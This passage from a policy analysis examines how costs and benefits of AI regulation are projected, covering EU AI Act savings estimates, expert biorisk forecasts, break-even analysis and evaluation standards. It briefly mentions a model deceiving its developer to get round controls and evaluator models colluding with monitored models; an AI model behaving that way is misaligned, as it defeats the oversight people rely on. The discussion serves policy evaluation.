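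The other large item, worth €68 million to €204 million a year, comes from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards are ready. Without standards, each company must work out how to comply on its own. The Commission started from its 2021 estimate that compliance and verification would cost €200 million to €600 million a year, and assumed that a lack of standards would add 34 percent.

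The 34 percent comes from the same survey, which had 44 responses. Of those who answered the question, a fifth expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no figure. Using 80 percent for the highest group and the midpoint for the other two gives an average of 34 percent, but only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to 57 percent and the maximum saving to about €340 million a year. Judging by the percentages, only 15 or 30 people seem to have answered the question. Companies that want a delay also have a reason to report high costs.

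The Commission then counted this saving for three full years, although under its proposal the last of the delayed duties would start by August 2028. A saving in 2029 is possible only if, without the delay, standards would still have been missing then. But the Commission did not count the ordinary compliance costs that companies avoid while they wait, and including them would make the saving larger.

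The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for calculating only savings in what it called a cost-benefit analysis. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should weigh savings against indirect costs and lost benefits. For instance, if governments take over encouraging staff training, they will have to pay for it. Companies that had already prepared for the original deadline may have to adapt twice.

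An omitted cost could easily cancel the smallest of the projected savings. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but qualify for an exemption, and estimated that 1,485 companies would each save €100, or €148,500 a year in total. Elsewhere in the document it values an official's time at €60,000 a year. If the 27 member states together needed three more officials to find the unregistered systems, the change would cost more than it saved.

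The Commission also published a much larger estimate for another part of the package, a digital wallet that companies could use to sign documents and prove their identity. Its *Digital package* page puts the saving at up to €150 billion a year if every company adopts the wallet. That is a higher adoption rate than the 90 percent RAND assumed in its estimate for electronic health records.

### Why the delay leaves the cost estimate untested

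The final version of the AI changes became law on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk duties were due to start. According to ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts begin on 2 August 2028.

Legislators also changed the provisions on which the Commission had based its savings estimates. Companies must still take reasonable measures to train their staff, so the largest AI saving will be smaller than projected. Legislators simplified registration for exempt systems but did not abolish it. Similarly, the Commission's cost estimate for the GDPR's rule on data protection officers was for a version that never took effect.

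The Commission wrote in 2025 that there were no reliable calculations of the AI Act's costs because most of it did not yet apply. It still used the 2021 estimate as the starting point for calculating the savings from delay. If that estimate was double the true cost, the projected savings are also double what they should be. The Commission plans to evaluate the law in 2029, eight years after the first estimate. By then, companies will have had about two years' experience with some high-risk duties and about one year with others.

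ACT also notes that postponing the deadline does not reduce the cost of complying once it arrives. The standards might reduce that cost if they are ready by then. Past forecasts of the cost of environmental rules were too high more often than too low, which is some reason to expect the same of forecasts for AI rules. But that pattern depends on companies finding cheaper ways to comply, and it is too early to know whether AI developers will.

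### How much safeguards would reduce catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey on how AI might change the risk of a man-made epidemic. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI.

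| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and stop users from bypassing the models' refusals. The other would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine tenths.

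This kind of estimate is the most useful to a policymaker because it gives the risk both with and without a policy, but the policy here is a strict one. Leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, so a rule adopted in only some countries might achieve much less. The experts also estimated the risk in a world that has the safeguards, which can differ from the effect of adopting them. Governments that require DNA screening may also be more careful about biosecurity in other ways, and experts may give a lower estimate for that reason.

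Most participants in the survey thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. An error of more than five years on a question about their own field is a reason to distrust the participants' sense of timing. It does not show whether the 1.5 percent estimate was right for a world in which AI has this ability. Nor would the absence of an epidemic in 2028, because an event with a 1.5 percent probability usually does not happen.

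RAND surveyed experts about a wider range of policies without asking for probabilities. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and can revise them. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The experts became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on.

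These ratings combine how desirable a measure is with how likely a government is to adopt it. A mandatory audit could therefore rank low because the experts expected Congress to reject it, even if it would reduce risk more than a voluntary standard. The study gives no numerical risk reductions, so it cannot show which of the two would reduce risk more. It makes one clear forecast, that comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and that period does not end until the 2030s.

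In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus tried to attach numerical forecasts to policies at a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question. They discussed which American policies would matter most under four scenarios for 2030. The organisers warned that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information or other forecasters might easily change them.

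None of the surviving forecasts can be scored yet. In one pair, the chance that more than ten actors will be at the forefront of AI in 2030 is 51 percent under one policy towards computer hardware and 68 percent under another. An actor is at the forefront if its training run uses at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first "transformative" AI, so judges in 2030 will first have to agree that such an AI exists. Even then, they can check only the forecast for the policy that was adopted. A single outcome will reveal little, because more than ten actors would be only 1.3 times as likely under one forecast as under the other.

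The workshop's written scenarios are easy to confuse with its forecasts. In one scenario, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which is almost exactly what happened, and China remains at least five years behind, which is wrong by years. The participants wrote it as one plausible story, so its details don't show how accurate the forecasts were.

### Break-even analysis

When nobody can estimate a policy's benefit, an analyst can instead calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. This is break-even analysis, and for a policy that reduces the risk of death the formula is

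risk reduction needed = cost ÷ (people at risk × value of one life)

US agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. They base the figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, they value a life at $10 million. On this measure, losing all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion government programme of AI safety research would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of that outcome by 3 in a million.

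The threshold is so low that the decision looks easy, which is a weakness of the method here. Almost any programme could pass, so the calculation cannot rank one against another. Nobody could later measure a change of 3 in a million. The method also leaves out the possibility that a programme raises the risk, for example by helping developers build more powerful systems sooner.

Break-even analysis is more informative when the harm is limited. The 2021 study estimated that the AI Act would cost €1.45 billion in 2025 with certification. At that annual cost, and if a life is worth €10 million, the law would have to prevent 145 deaths a year, or other harm of the same value, to break even. A regulator could compare that number with the known failures of medical software or industrial machines. For the biological safeguards, the experts' estimates imply at least 850 deaths avoided a year on average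 (0.85 percent of 100,000), worth $8.5 billion. If the experts overstated the effect a hundredfold, the safeguards would still be worth up to $85 million a year.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same value of life to calculate how much the country should spend. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, he reasons that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output of $86,000 per person. Jones also compares AI with the Covid pandemic. The country gave up about 4 percent of GDP to slow a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected, so he argues it should be willing to pay far more to prevent something that could kill everyone.

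Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk of extinction. By the break-even formula, that spending would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 11,000 each year. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending came to slightly more than 8 percent of GDP overall, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

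Unlike break-even analysis, Jones's model requires forecasts. It uses a range instead of a single forecast, and the 8 percent figure depends on the range he chose. The most uncertain input, how much a dollar of spending reduces the risk, is also the one that matters most for policy. The best budget is zero in a third of the simulations, and an analyst who thinks current safety research achieves nothing would also set it at zero, however dangerous AI is.

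### Whether risk probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk at all. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

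One way to estimate the chance that people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. But no past event, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, is similar enough to serve as a reference class. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government.

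That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

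Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which normally shows whom to believe, cannot do so for forecasts of very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

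This argument overstates the difficulty somewhat, because few of the events in its imagined test are rare. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to each of 1,000 events that really have a one-in-a-million chance would expect about ten to happen and would almost certainly see none, so a test of rare events could expose the error quickly. But the argument still holds for extinction, since nobody has a thousand similar events to test forecasters on, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over.

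Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on its safety or take up forecasting. They accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, which people can check. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

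This last claim is the weakest part of their argument. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. The same uncertainty should lead governments to ask whether a policy would still be acceptable if the risk were high. More importantly for policy projections, another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a measure would change the probability of doom, and a single estimate has no clear baseline. Climate forecasters can describe a world without any effort to cut emissions, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask.

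### The case for conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts answer part of this objection because they state what the forecaster assumes about the world. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a public agency run a set of AI models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would regularly estimate the probability of specific disasters if the developer carried on with its plans. If the probability passed a threshold, the developer would have to pause until it fell.

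Abaluck mainly argues that existing safety commitments may come too late, because most take effect once a model has shown a dangerous ability. The virology result supports him, since experts had expected AI to take at least five more years to match the virologists. The participants were badly wrong about that timing, but policymakers can still use their 1.5 percent estimate because it was conditional, assuming only that AI had matched the virologists.

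A forecast can be checked only if it specifies the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the place and the AI system's role. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the general public before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecast is the probability that, by June 2029, an incident anywhere in the world kills at least a million people and would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without access to that model.

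Forecasters would first have to show they are accurate on events that happen more often, such as release dates and benchmark results. Abaluck reports that the best AI models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters, so he would use both for now. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that skill with release dates is no evidence of skill with disasters. Abaluck's partial answer is to include events more closely related to the danger, such as security incidents and progress in laboratory troubleshooting. Their main disagreement is over whether those events are similar enough to disasters, which no one has yet tested.

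A threshold also creates the risk that developers will hide information and that the evaluating models will cooperate with the models they are supposed to watch. Abaluck suggests penalizing concealment heavily and using evaluators from several sources. He gives no exact threshold, but he thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action.

Abaluck concedes that forecasts of each possible policy's effects would be more useful than forecasts that assume current plans continue. He sets the policy forecasts aside because they depend so heavily on the details of the policy. A regulator could therefore learn from his system that something must be done, but not whether a pause, an audit or DNA screening would do the most good.

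## A standard for projections in AI governance

Governments already have rules for most of what a good projection needs, so a standard for AI policy can start from those. Officials in the United States, Britain and the EU must describe what would happen without a policy before they estimate its effect, and must say how uncertain the estimate is. They follow these rules unevenly, and the rules do little to bind legislators, companies and campaign groups, who produced many of the figures in the debate over AI.

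### What official rules require

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The current version dates from September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but the next administration's deregulation order (White House, 2025) required OMB to reinstate it. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, after agencies had applied the newer version to proposed rules for less than a year.

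The change matters for policies against distant harms. Under the 2003 text, agencies discount future benefits at both 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 text used 2 percent. Preventing a $100 billion loss thirty years from now is worth $55 billion today at 2 percent and $13 billion at 7 percent.

| | US: Circular A-4 (2003) | UK: Green Book (2026) | EU: Better Regulation guidelines (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
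| Applies to | Major rules from federal agencies | Large spending proposals and regulations | Commission proposals with significant effects |
| Baseline | Best assessment of the world without the rule | Business as usual, always one of the options compared | Current policy continues |
| Uncertainty | Formal probability analysis if effects reach $1 billion a year | A central estimate with a range, and a correction for optimism bias | Tests of how the result changes with key assumptions |
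| Later evaluation | Not required | A plan, with its cost, before final approval | A plan for monitoring and evaluation |

Britain has the most demanding rules for evaluators. Departments must register each evaluation, and the UK government expects them to spend more on evaluating new and untested approaches, which would include most AI policy, than on familiar ones. In the United States, a 1980 law requires agencies to review rules within ten years if they significantly affect many small businesses, but the review does not have to compare the forecast with the outcome.

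The European Commission announced in April 2026 that it would gradually revise its better regulation system. Its *Better regulation* page still listed the 2021 guidelines in late August, but by early December it had issued a new handbook, which probably replaces at least part of the 2021 text. An environmental law charity accused the Commission of weakening scrutiny and favouring large companies, in a statement that Penfrat (2026) quoted on social media.

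### How often officials follow them

OMB told Congress that it reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, not counting those that only move federal money between recipients. Eleven of them (36.7 percent) did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). Circular A-4 lets agencies describe an effect in words when it is hard to measure, but the article argues that agencies also leave out figures they have the evidence to estimate. It quotes Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two University of Chicago professors, who warn that these gaps may lead to both too much and too little regulation, because nobody can tell whether the unquantified benefits exceed the known costs.

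In 2019, the British Prime Minister's Implementation Unit reviewed £432 billion of spending on major projects. It found that only 8 percent of that spending had robust plans for evaluating its impact.

According to European Parliament research service figures quoted by ClientEarth (2026), the charity that criticised the handbook, the Commission put forward 80 legislative proposals from December 2024 to early 2026, and 18 of them had an impact assessment. Another 25 had or were due to have a staff working document, which leaves 37 with neither. Some of the 37 may have been too minor to need an assessment. But in November 2025, after a complaint by ClientEarth and other groups, the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had used urgency to skip steps for its first package of simplified laws. EEB's *The Commission wants Better Regulation,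 but for whom?* (2026), a statement from a federation of environmental groups, criticises the Commission for trying to write a definition of urgency into the rules instead of using the exemption less.

The Commission has since promised more assessments and says it will strictly limit the exemptions, according to The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026). The Good Lobby, a campaign group, thinks the definition of urgency is still broad enough to excuse almost any omission.

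Even full compliance would leave a gap, because the rules mostly cover governments and not legislatures. Circular A-4 does not apply to Congress, so a member can introduce an AI bill without estimating its effects. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that the European Parliament and the member states assess few of their own amendments. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were added through such amendments, so the 2021 cost estimate did not cover them. Bruegel also criticizes the quality of the EU's later evaluations.

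### Requirements drawn from past failures

The record suggests seven requirements for anyone who attaches a number to an AI policy.

The analyst should give the counterfactual as a number, for the same date as the projection. A mistaken baseline was the most common cause of error in the EPA forecasts that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, and RAND's projection for electronic records included adoption that would have happened anyway. British analysts should normally show the absolute result of each option, including business as usual, and not only the difference between them. Under that rule, the chip industry's headline figures would have been 70,000 jobs with subsidies and 28,000 without, and readers could have questioned the second figure.

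The projection needs a range, because a single figure doesn't show how much the result depends on one or two guesses. The UK government defines the central figure as the most likely value, but lets analysts use the probability-weighted average. When most rules are cheap and a few are very expensive, the most likely cost is below the average, and a government that always budgets for the most likely cost will underestimate the total. The average should therefore be the headline figure, as it was in the standard of accuracy that a court applied to the EPA's biofuel forecasts.

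Where similar policies exist, a projection should start from their results, including those of the policies that failed. For example, officials who relied on published trials of nudges would have expected six times the effect that government teams achieved. AI regulators could begin by recording the errors in earlier forecasts for data protection and cybersecurity rules. An analyst who finds no similar policy should say so rather than apply a correction from a different field, such as railways.

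Projections should give separate numbers for potential and likely effects, with the likely one first. RAND warned that its estimated savings were only potential, but that warning was missing by the time they became a presidential campaign promise. The Commission's estimate that universal use of a digital wallet would save €150 billion should appear next to the saving at the adoption level officials expect.

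A projection must name an outcome, a date and a source of data. Supporters and critics of the chip export controls can both claim they were right because few of their 2022 projections did this. Nobody can check the Commission's projected saving from the GDPR because nobody collected the data. If no data exist, the sponsor should pay to collect them before the policy starts. The projection should also state which version of the policy it assumes, so that legislators who rewrite the policy know they need a new projection.

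Forecasters should disclose who paid for the work and who gains from the result. Disclosure helps readers judge in which direction a forecast might err, as it would have with the rival forecasts of Huawei's output, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. A ministry can have an interest without a sponsor, since it usually wants its own law to pass. Publishing the calculation is even more useful, because opponents can then change the assumptions and see how the result differs.

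A policy's budget should include an independent evaluation. The US government paid acute care hospitals about $21 billion to adopt electronic records, yet nobody measured the national saving. A thousandth of that would have provided $21 million for research. Data collection has to begin as soon as the proposal becomes public, because companies may react early. Chip makers, for example, did most of their extra hiring before the Chips Act passed.

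### Different tests for different claims

These requirements cannot apply in the same way to a legal bill, a market share and a catastrophe.

| | Compliance cost | Market outcome | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Cost of the AI Act to a developer | China's lag behind American AI | Chance of an epidemic that AI helped cause |
| Counterfactual | What companies already spend on the same work | The outcome with and without the policy | The chance with and without the policy |
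| Range | Separate ranges for cost per company and number of companies | Separate forecasts for likely changes in the policy | Spread across forecasters, including no effect and a harmful one |
| Reference class | Earlier forecasts of regulatory cost | A few earlier subsidies or trade controls | Usually none |
| What to measure | Spending and compliance in a sample of companies | A named statistic, against a comparison group chosen in advance | Intermediate outcomes, every year |
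| When to judge | One or two years after the duties begin | Three to five years | Never directly |

Projections of compliance costs should face the strictest test because they are the easiest to check. In 2029, an evaluator could ask a random sample of developers whether they spent about €29,277 per high-risk system, as the 2021 study projected. The evaluator should also check whether they did the compliance work.

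For market outcomes, the hardest part is agreeing on a measure, as the comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia showed.

Ordinary ranges don't capture the risk of rare disasters. Officials often plan for a bad case using a P90, the value that only one case in ten exceeds. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the P90 loss and the most likely loss for that year are both zero, but the average loss is $10 billion. The UK government warns that such ranges often miss extreme risks. Analysts who follow the rules mechanically could report that there is no danger.

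### A worked proposal

Suppose a bill would require that outside testers attack the safeguards of every advanced AI model before its release, and that developers fix the weaknesses the testers find. The sponsors project that it will cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. These figures are invented.

A break-even calculation divides the bill's cost by the reduction in the probability of disaster. The bill is worth its cost if the disaster would do at least $400 billion of damage ($2 billion ÷ 0.005), which equals 40,000 deaths at the $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At a realisation rate of 0.4, the probability falls by only 0.2 percentage points and the threshold rises to $1 trillion, or 100,000 deaths. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

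| Assumption | Cut in the yearly chance | Damage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors are right | 0.5 points | $400bn |
| Developers would have cut the chance to 0.8% without the bill | 0.3 points | $667bn |
| A 25% chance of the full effect, a 50% chance of 0.2 points and a 25% chance of none | 0.225 points on average | $889bn |
| Realisation rate of 0.4 | 0.2 points | $1tn |
| The chance was really 0.1%, and the bill halves it | 0.05 points | $4tn |

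The realisation rate of 0.4 is a stress test, not a correction. It is close to the provisional rate for American chip jobs, but that rate is not evidence of how well safety testing works. Sponsors can also calculate the rate at which the bill stops being worthwhile, which British officials call a switching value. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the switching value is 0.08. The debate can then focus on whether the testing could be that ineffective.

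The sponsors would have to explain where the 1 percent comes from and how much forecasters disagree about it. They would also have to consider whether the bill could raise the risk, perhaps by leading developers to release models from countries without such a law.

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens would not settle the question. If the bill has no effect, the probability of ten years without a disaster is 90.4 percent (0.99 to the tenth power). If the bill works as projected, it is 95.1 percent. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely would be 51 percent confident that the bill worked after a decade without a disaster. It would take almost 600 years without a disaster for that record to be twenty times as likely if the bill worked as if it had no effect.

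A disaster would not settle the question either. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 9.6 percent if the bill does nothing and 4.9 percent if it works as promised. After a disaster, the same person would still give the bill about a one in three chance of having worked, although newspapers would probably call it a failure.

### Choosing intermediate outcomes

The sponsors therefore need to name something that the bill should change as a step toward lowering the risk, and that happens often enough to count. Suppose testers run a standard set of 200 attacks before the law takes effect, and 40 percent get past the safeguards. The sponsors project that 20 percent will do so two years later. If the attacks are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so a 20-point fall would be easy to distinguish from no change. In practice, similar attacks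 tend to succeed or fail together, so the testers would need a larger and more varied set.

Safeguards might also improve without the law. A lottery could decide which models the testers examine in the first year, with the others as a comparison group. The comparison would be rough because there are few leading developers. Each would also apply what it learned from its tested models to its untested ones, which would make the law look less effective than it is.

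Sponsors must choose the outcome before the results arrive. If a law had no effect on any of ten unrelated measures, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one showed a statistically significant change, and sponsors could then pick that one. Sponsors should also keep some of the attacks secret, so that developers cannot train a model to pass the test.

An intermediate outcome can undermine the projection much more easily than it can confirm it. Halving the rate of successful attacks does not prove that the chance of a disaster has halved, since a determined group may need only one attack that works. But if the rate stays the same, the bill is not reducing the risk in the way its sponsors said it would.

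### Whether incident reports could help

State laws may already provide some of the data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

These reports would be a poor measure of risk on their own. Most of the incidents in California's definition involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most near misses fall outside the definition, although they are the events that would happen often enough to reveal a trend.

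Suppose developers report an average of four incidents a year and the bill halves the true rate. A single year with two or fewer reports would not show this, because that would happen by chance almost a quarter of the time without the bill. Over five years, the expected total would be 20 without the bill and 10 with it. Without the bill, a total of 10 or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

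The number of reports can also rise when the danger does not. Testing will uncover incidents, so an increase in the first years could mean the bill is working. The evaluator would also have to allow for the growing use of AI. If reports double while use quadruples, the rate per use has halved.

California's office must publish its findings each year in anonymised, aggregated form, so an evaluator would need legal access to the original reports. Many developers will have to report to both states, so adding the two counts would include some incidents twice.

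The two states could fix these problems by agreeing on one definition, requiring developers to report near misses, and recording the cause of each incident. If they did so soon, they would have several years of data from before a federal bill took effect, more than the evaluators of most policies have.

### Harms without precedent

One objection to this standard is that it favours inaction on harms that have never happened. Companies can itemise what a safety rule costs them, while its supporters can offer only disputed probabilities. This gives the rule's opponents an advantage with politicians who trust numbers.

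The danger raised in the objection is real, but the standard would require sponsors only to state what they expect and why, not to prove it. When nobody can estimate the benefit, they could give a break-even threshold instead. British rules also allow a proposal to count as good value when its measured benefits are smaller than its costs, provided it has large benefits that nobody can price.

Opponents of the bill also rely on a projection, because business as usual carries risks too. If they accept that a disaster would cost $10 trillion but reject the bill because of its cost, they are assuming that the bill would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by less than 0.02 percentage points. They may have good reasons for that assumption, and they should state them.

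If a real emergency leaves no time for an assessment, a legislature could pass the law first, require a projection within six months, and let the law expire after three years unless it votes to renew it. The expiry date would guard against a repeat of the EU's first simplification package, where officials cited urgency to skip the usual steps for making lasting changes. However, developers who expect the law to lapse may put off spending on compliance.

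### Evaluations that finish too late

AI may also change faster than evaluators can work. Energy Trust of Oregon needed years to check its forecasts even for insulation, which hardly changes. By the time an evaluation of testing rules appears, the tested models may no longer be in use.

Faster measurement would help. Every few months, testers can publish the share of attacks that succeed. They would have to replace old attacks as models became resistant to them, but could keep some each time so that results could be compared across rounds.

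Forecasts also last longer if they depend on what AI can do instead of on the date, as the biosecurity experts' conditional estimates did.

Legislators can also plan to change course. The UK government recommends considering options that keep a choice open until more information arrives, especially when a decision is hard to reverse. Its *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) also describes revised advice on "Test and Learn", which involves trying a policy on a small scale, measuring the result and adjusting it. A bill could start with a few developers and set a date for deciding whether to extend it.

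None of this would fix a law written for the wrong technology. But a late evaluation would still show how far companies comply, what compliance costs and how much sponsors tend to exaggerate. These facts would improve the next forecast even if the AI models had changed.

### Opponents' figures and deregulatory savings

Opponents' cost estimates and the savings governments promise from removing rules should meet the same test. Removing a rule is also a policy with its own counterfactual, and the savings depend on what companies would do once the rule is gone.

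Suppose a later government repeals the testing bill and claims this will save companies $2 billion a year. If developers keep doing 40 percent of the testing because their customers want it, the saving is $1.2 billion. If the repeal also raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it does more harm than good if the disaster would cost more than $600 billion.

American policy now treats the two directions differently. Under the 2025 deregulation order, agencies must identify ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) applies the order to any significant rule with a total cost above zero, even one that costs $1 million and prevents $1 billion of damage.

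*Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' rules for the president, encourages agencies to bring forward more repeals. According to *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), an article in The Regulatory Review, the memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". The article argues that the memo effectively directs OIRA to overlook evidence that a repeal is costly.

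Freedom and a lower chance of catastrophe are both real benefits that are hard to price. If one agency may repeal a rule partly for unquantified gains in freedom, another should be able to issue a rule partly for unquantified gains in safety. Both should have to state how large the unquantified benefit would need to be to justify the decision.

The EU is moving towards equal treatment in one respect, since the Commission says it now assesses simplification packages that it would once have exempted. The Commission also wants to use a simplified cost model to assess changes made by the Parliament and the member states. The Good Lobby fears that this would be crude. If the model includes only the cost of rules, it will be as one-sided as the estimate for the Digital Omnibus.

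The amount of work that goes into a projection should depend on the stakes, as British rules already require. A small campaign group cannot run a lottery or fund a five-year study, but it can state its counterfactual, give a range, publish the calculation and name its funders. A think tank whose figure could decide the fate of a law should do more.

A court cannot strike down a trade association's forecast as one struck down the EPA's, but a legislative committee can ask every witness who presents a projection the same questions. In the dispute over the AI Act, just asking how many systems would be high-risk would have eliminated most of the €31 billion estimate.
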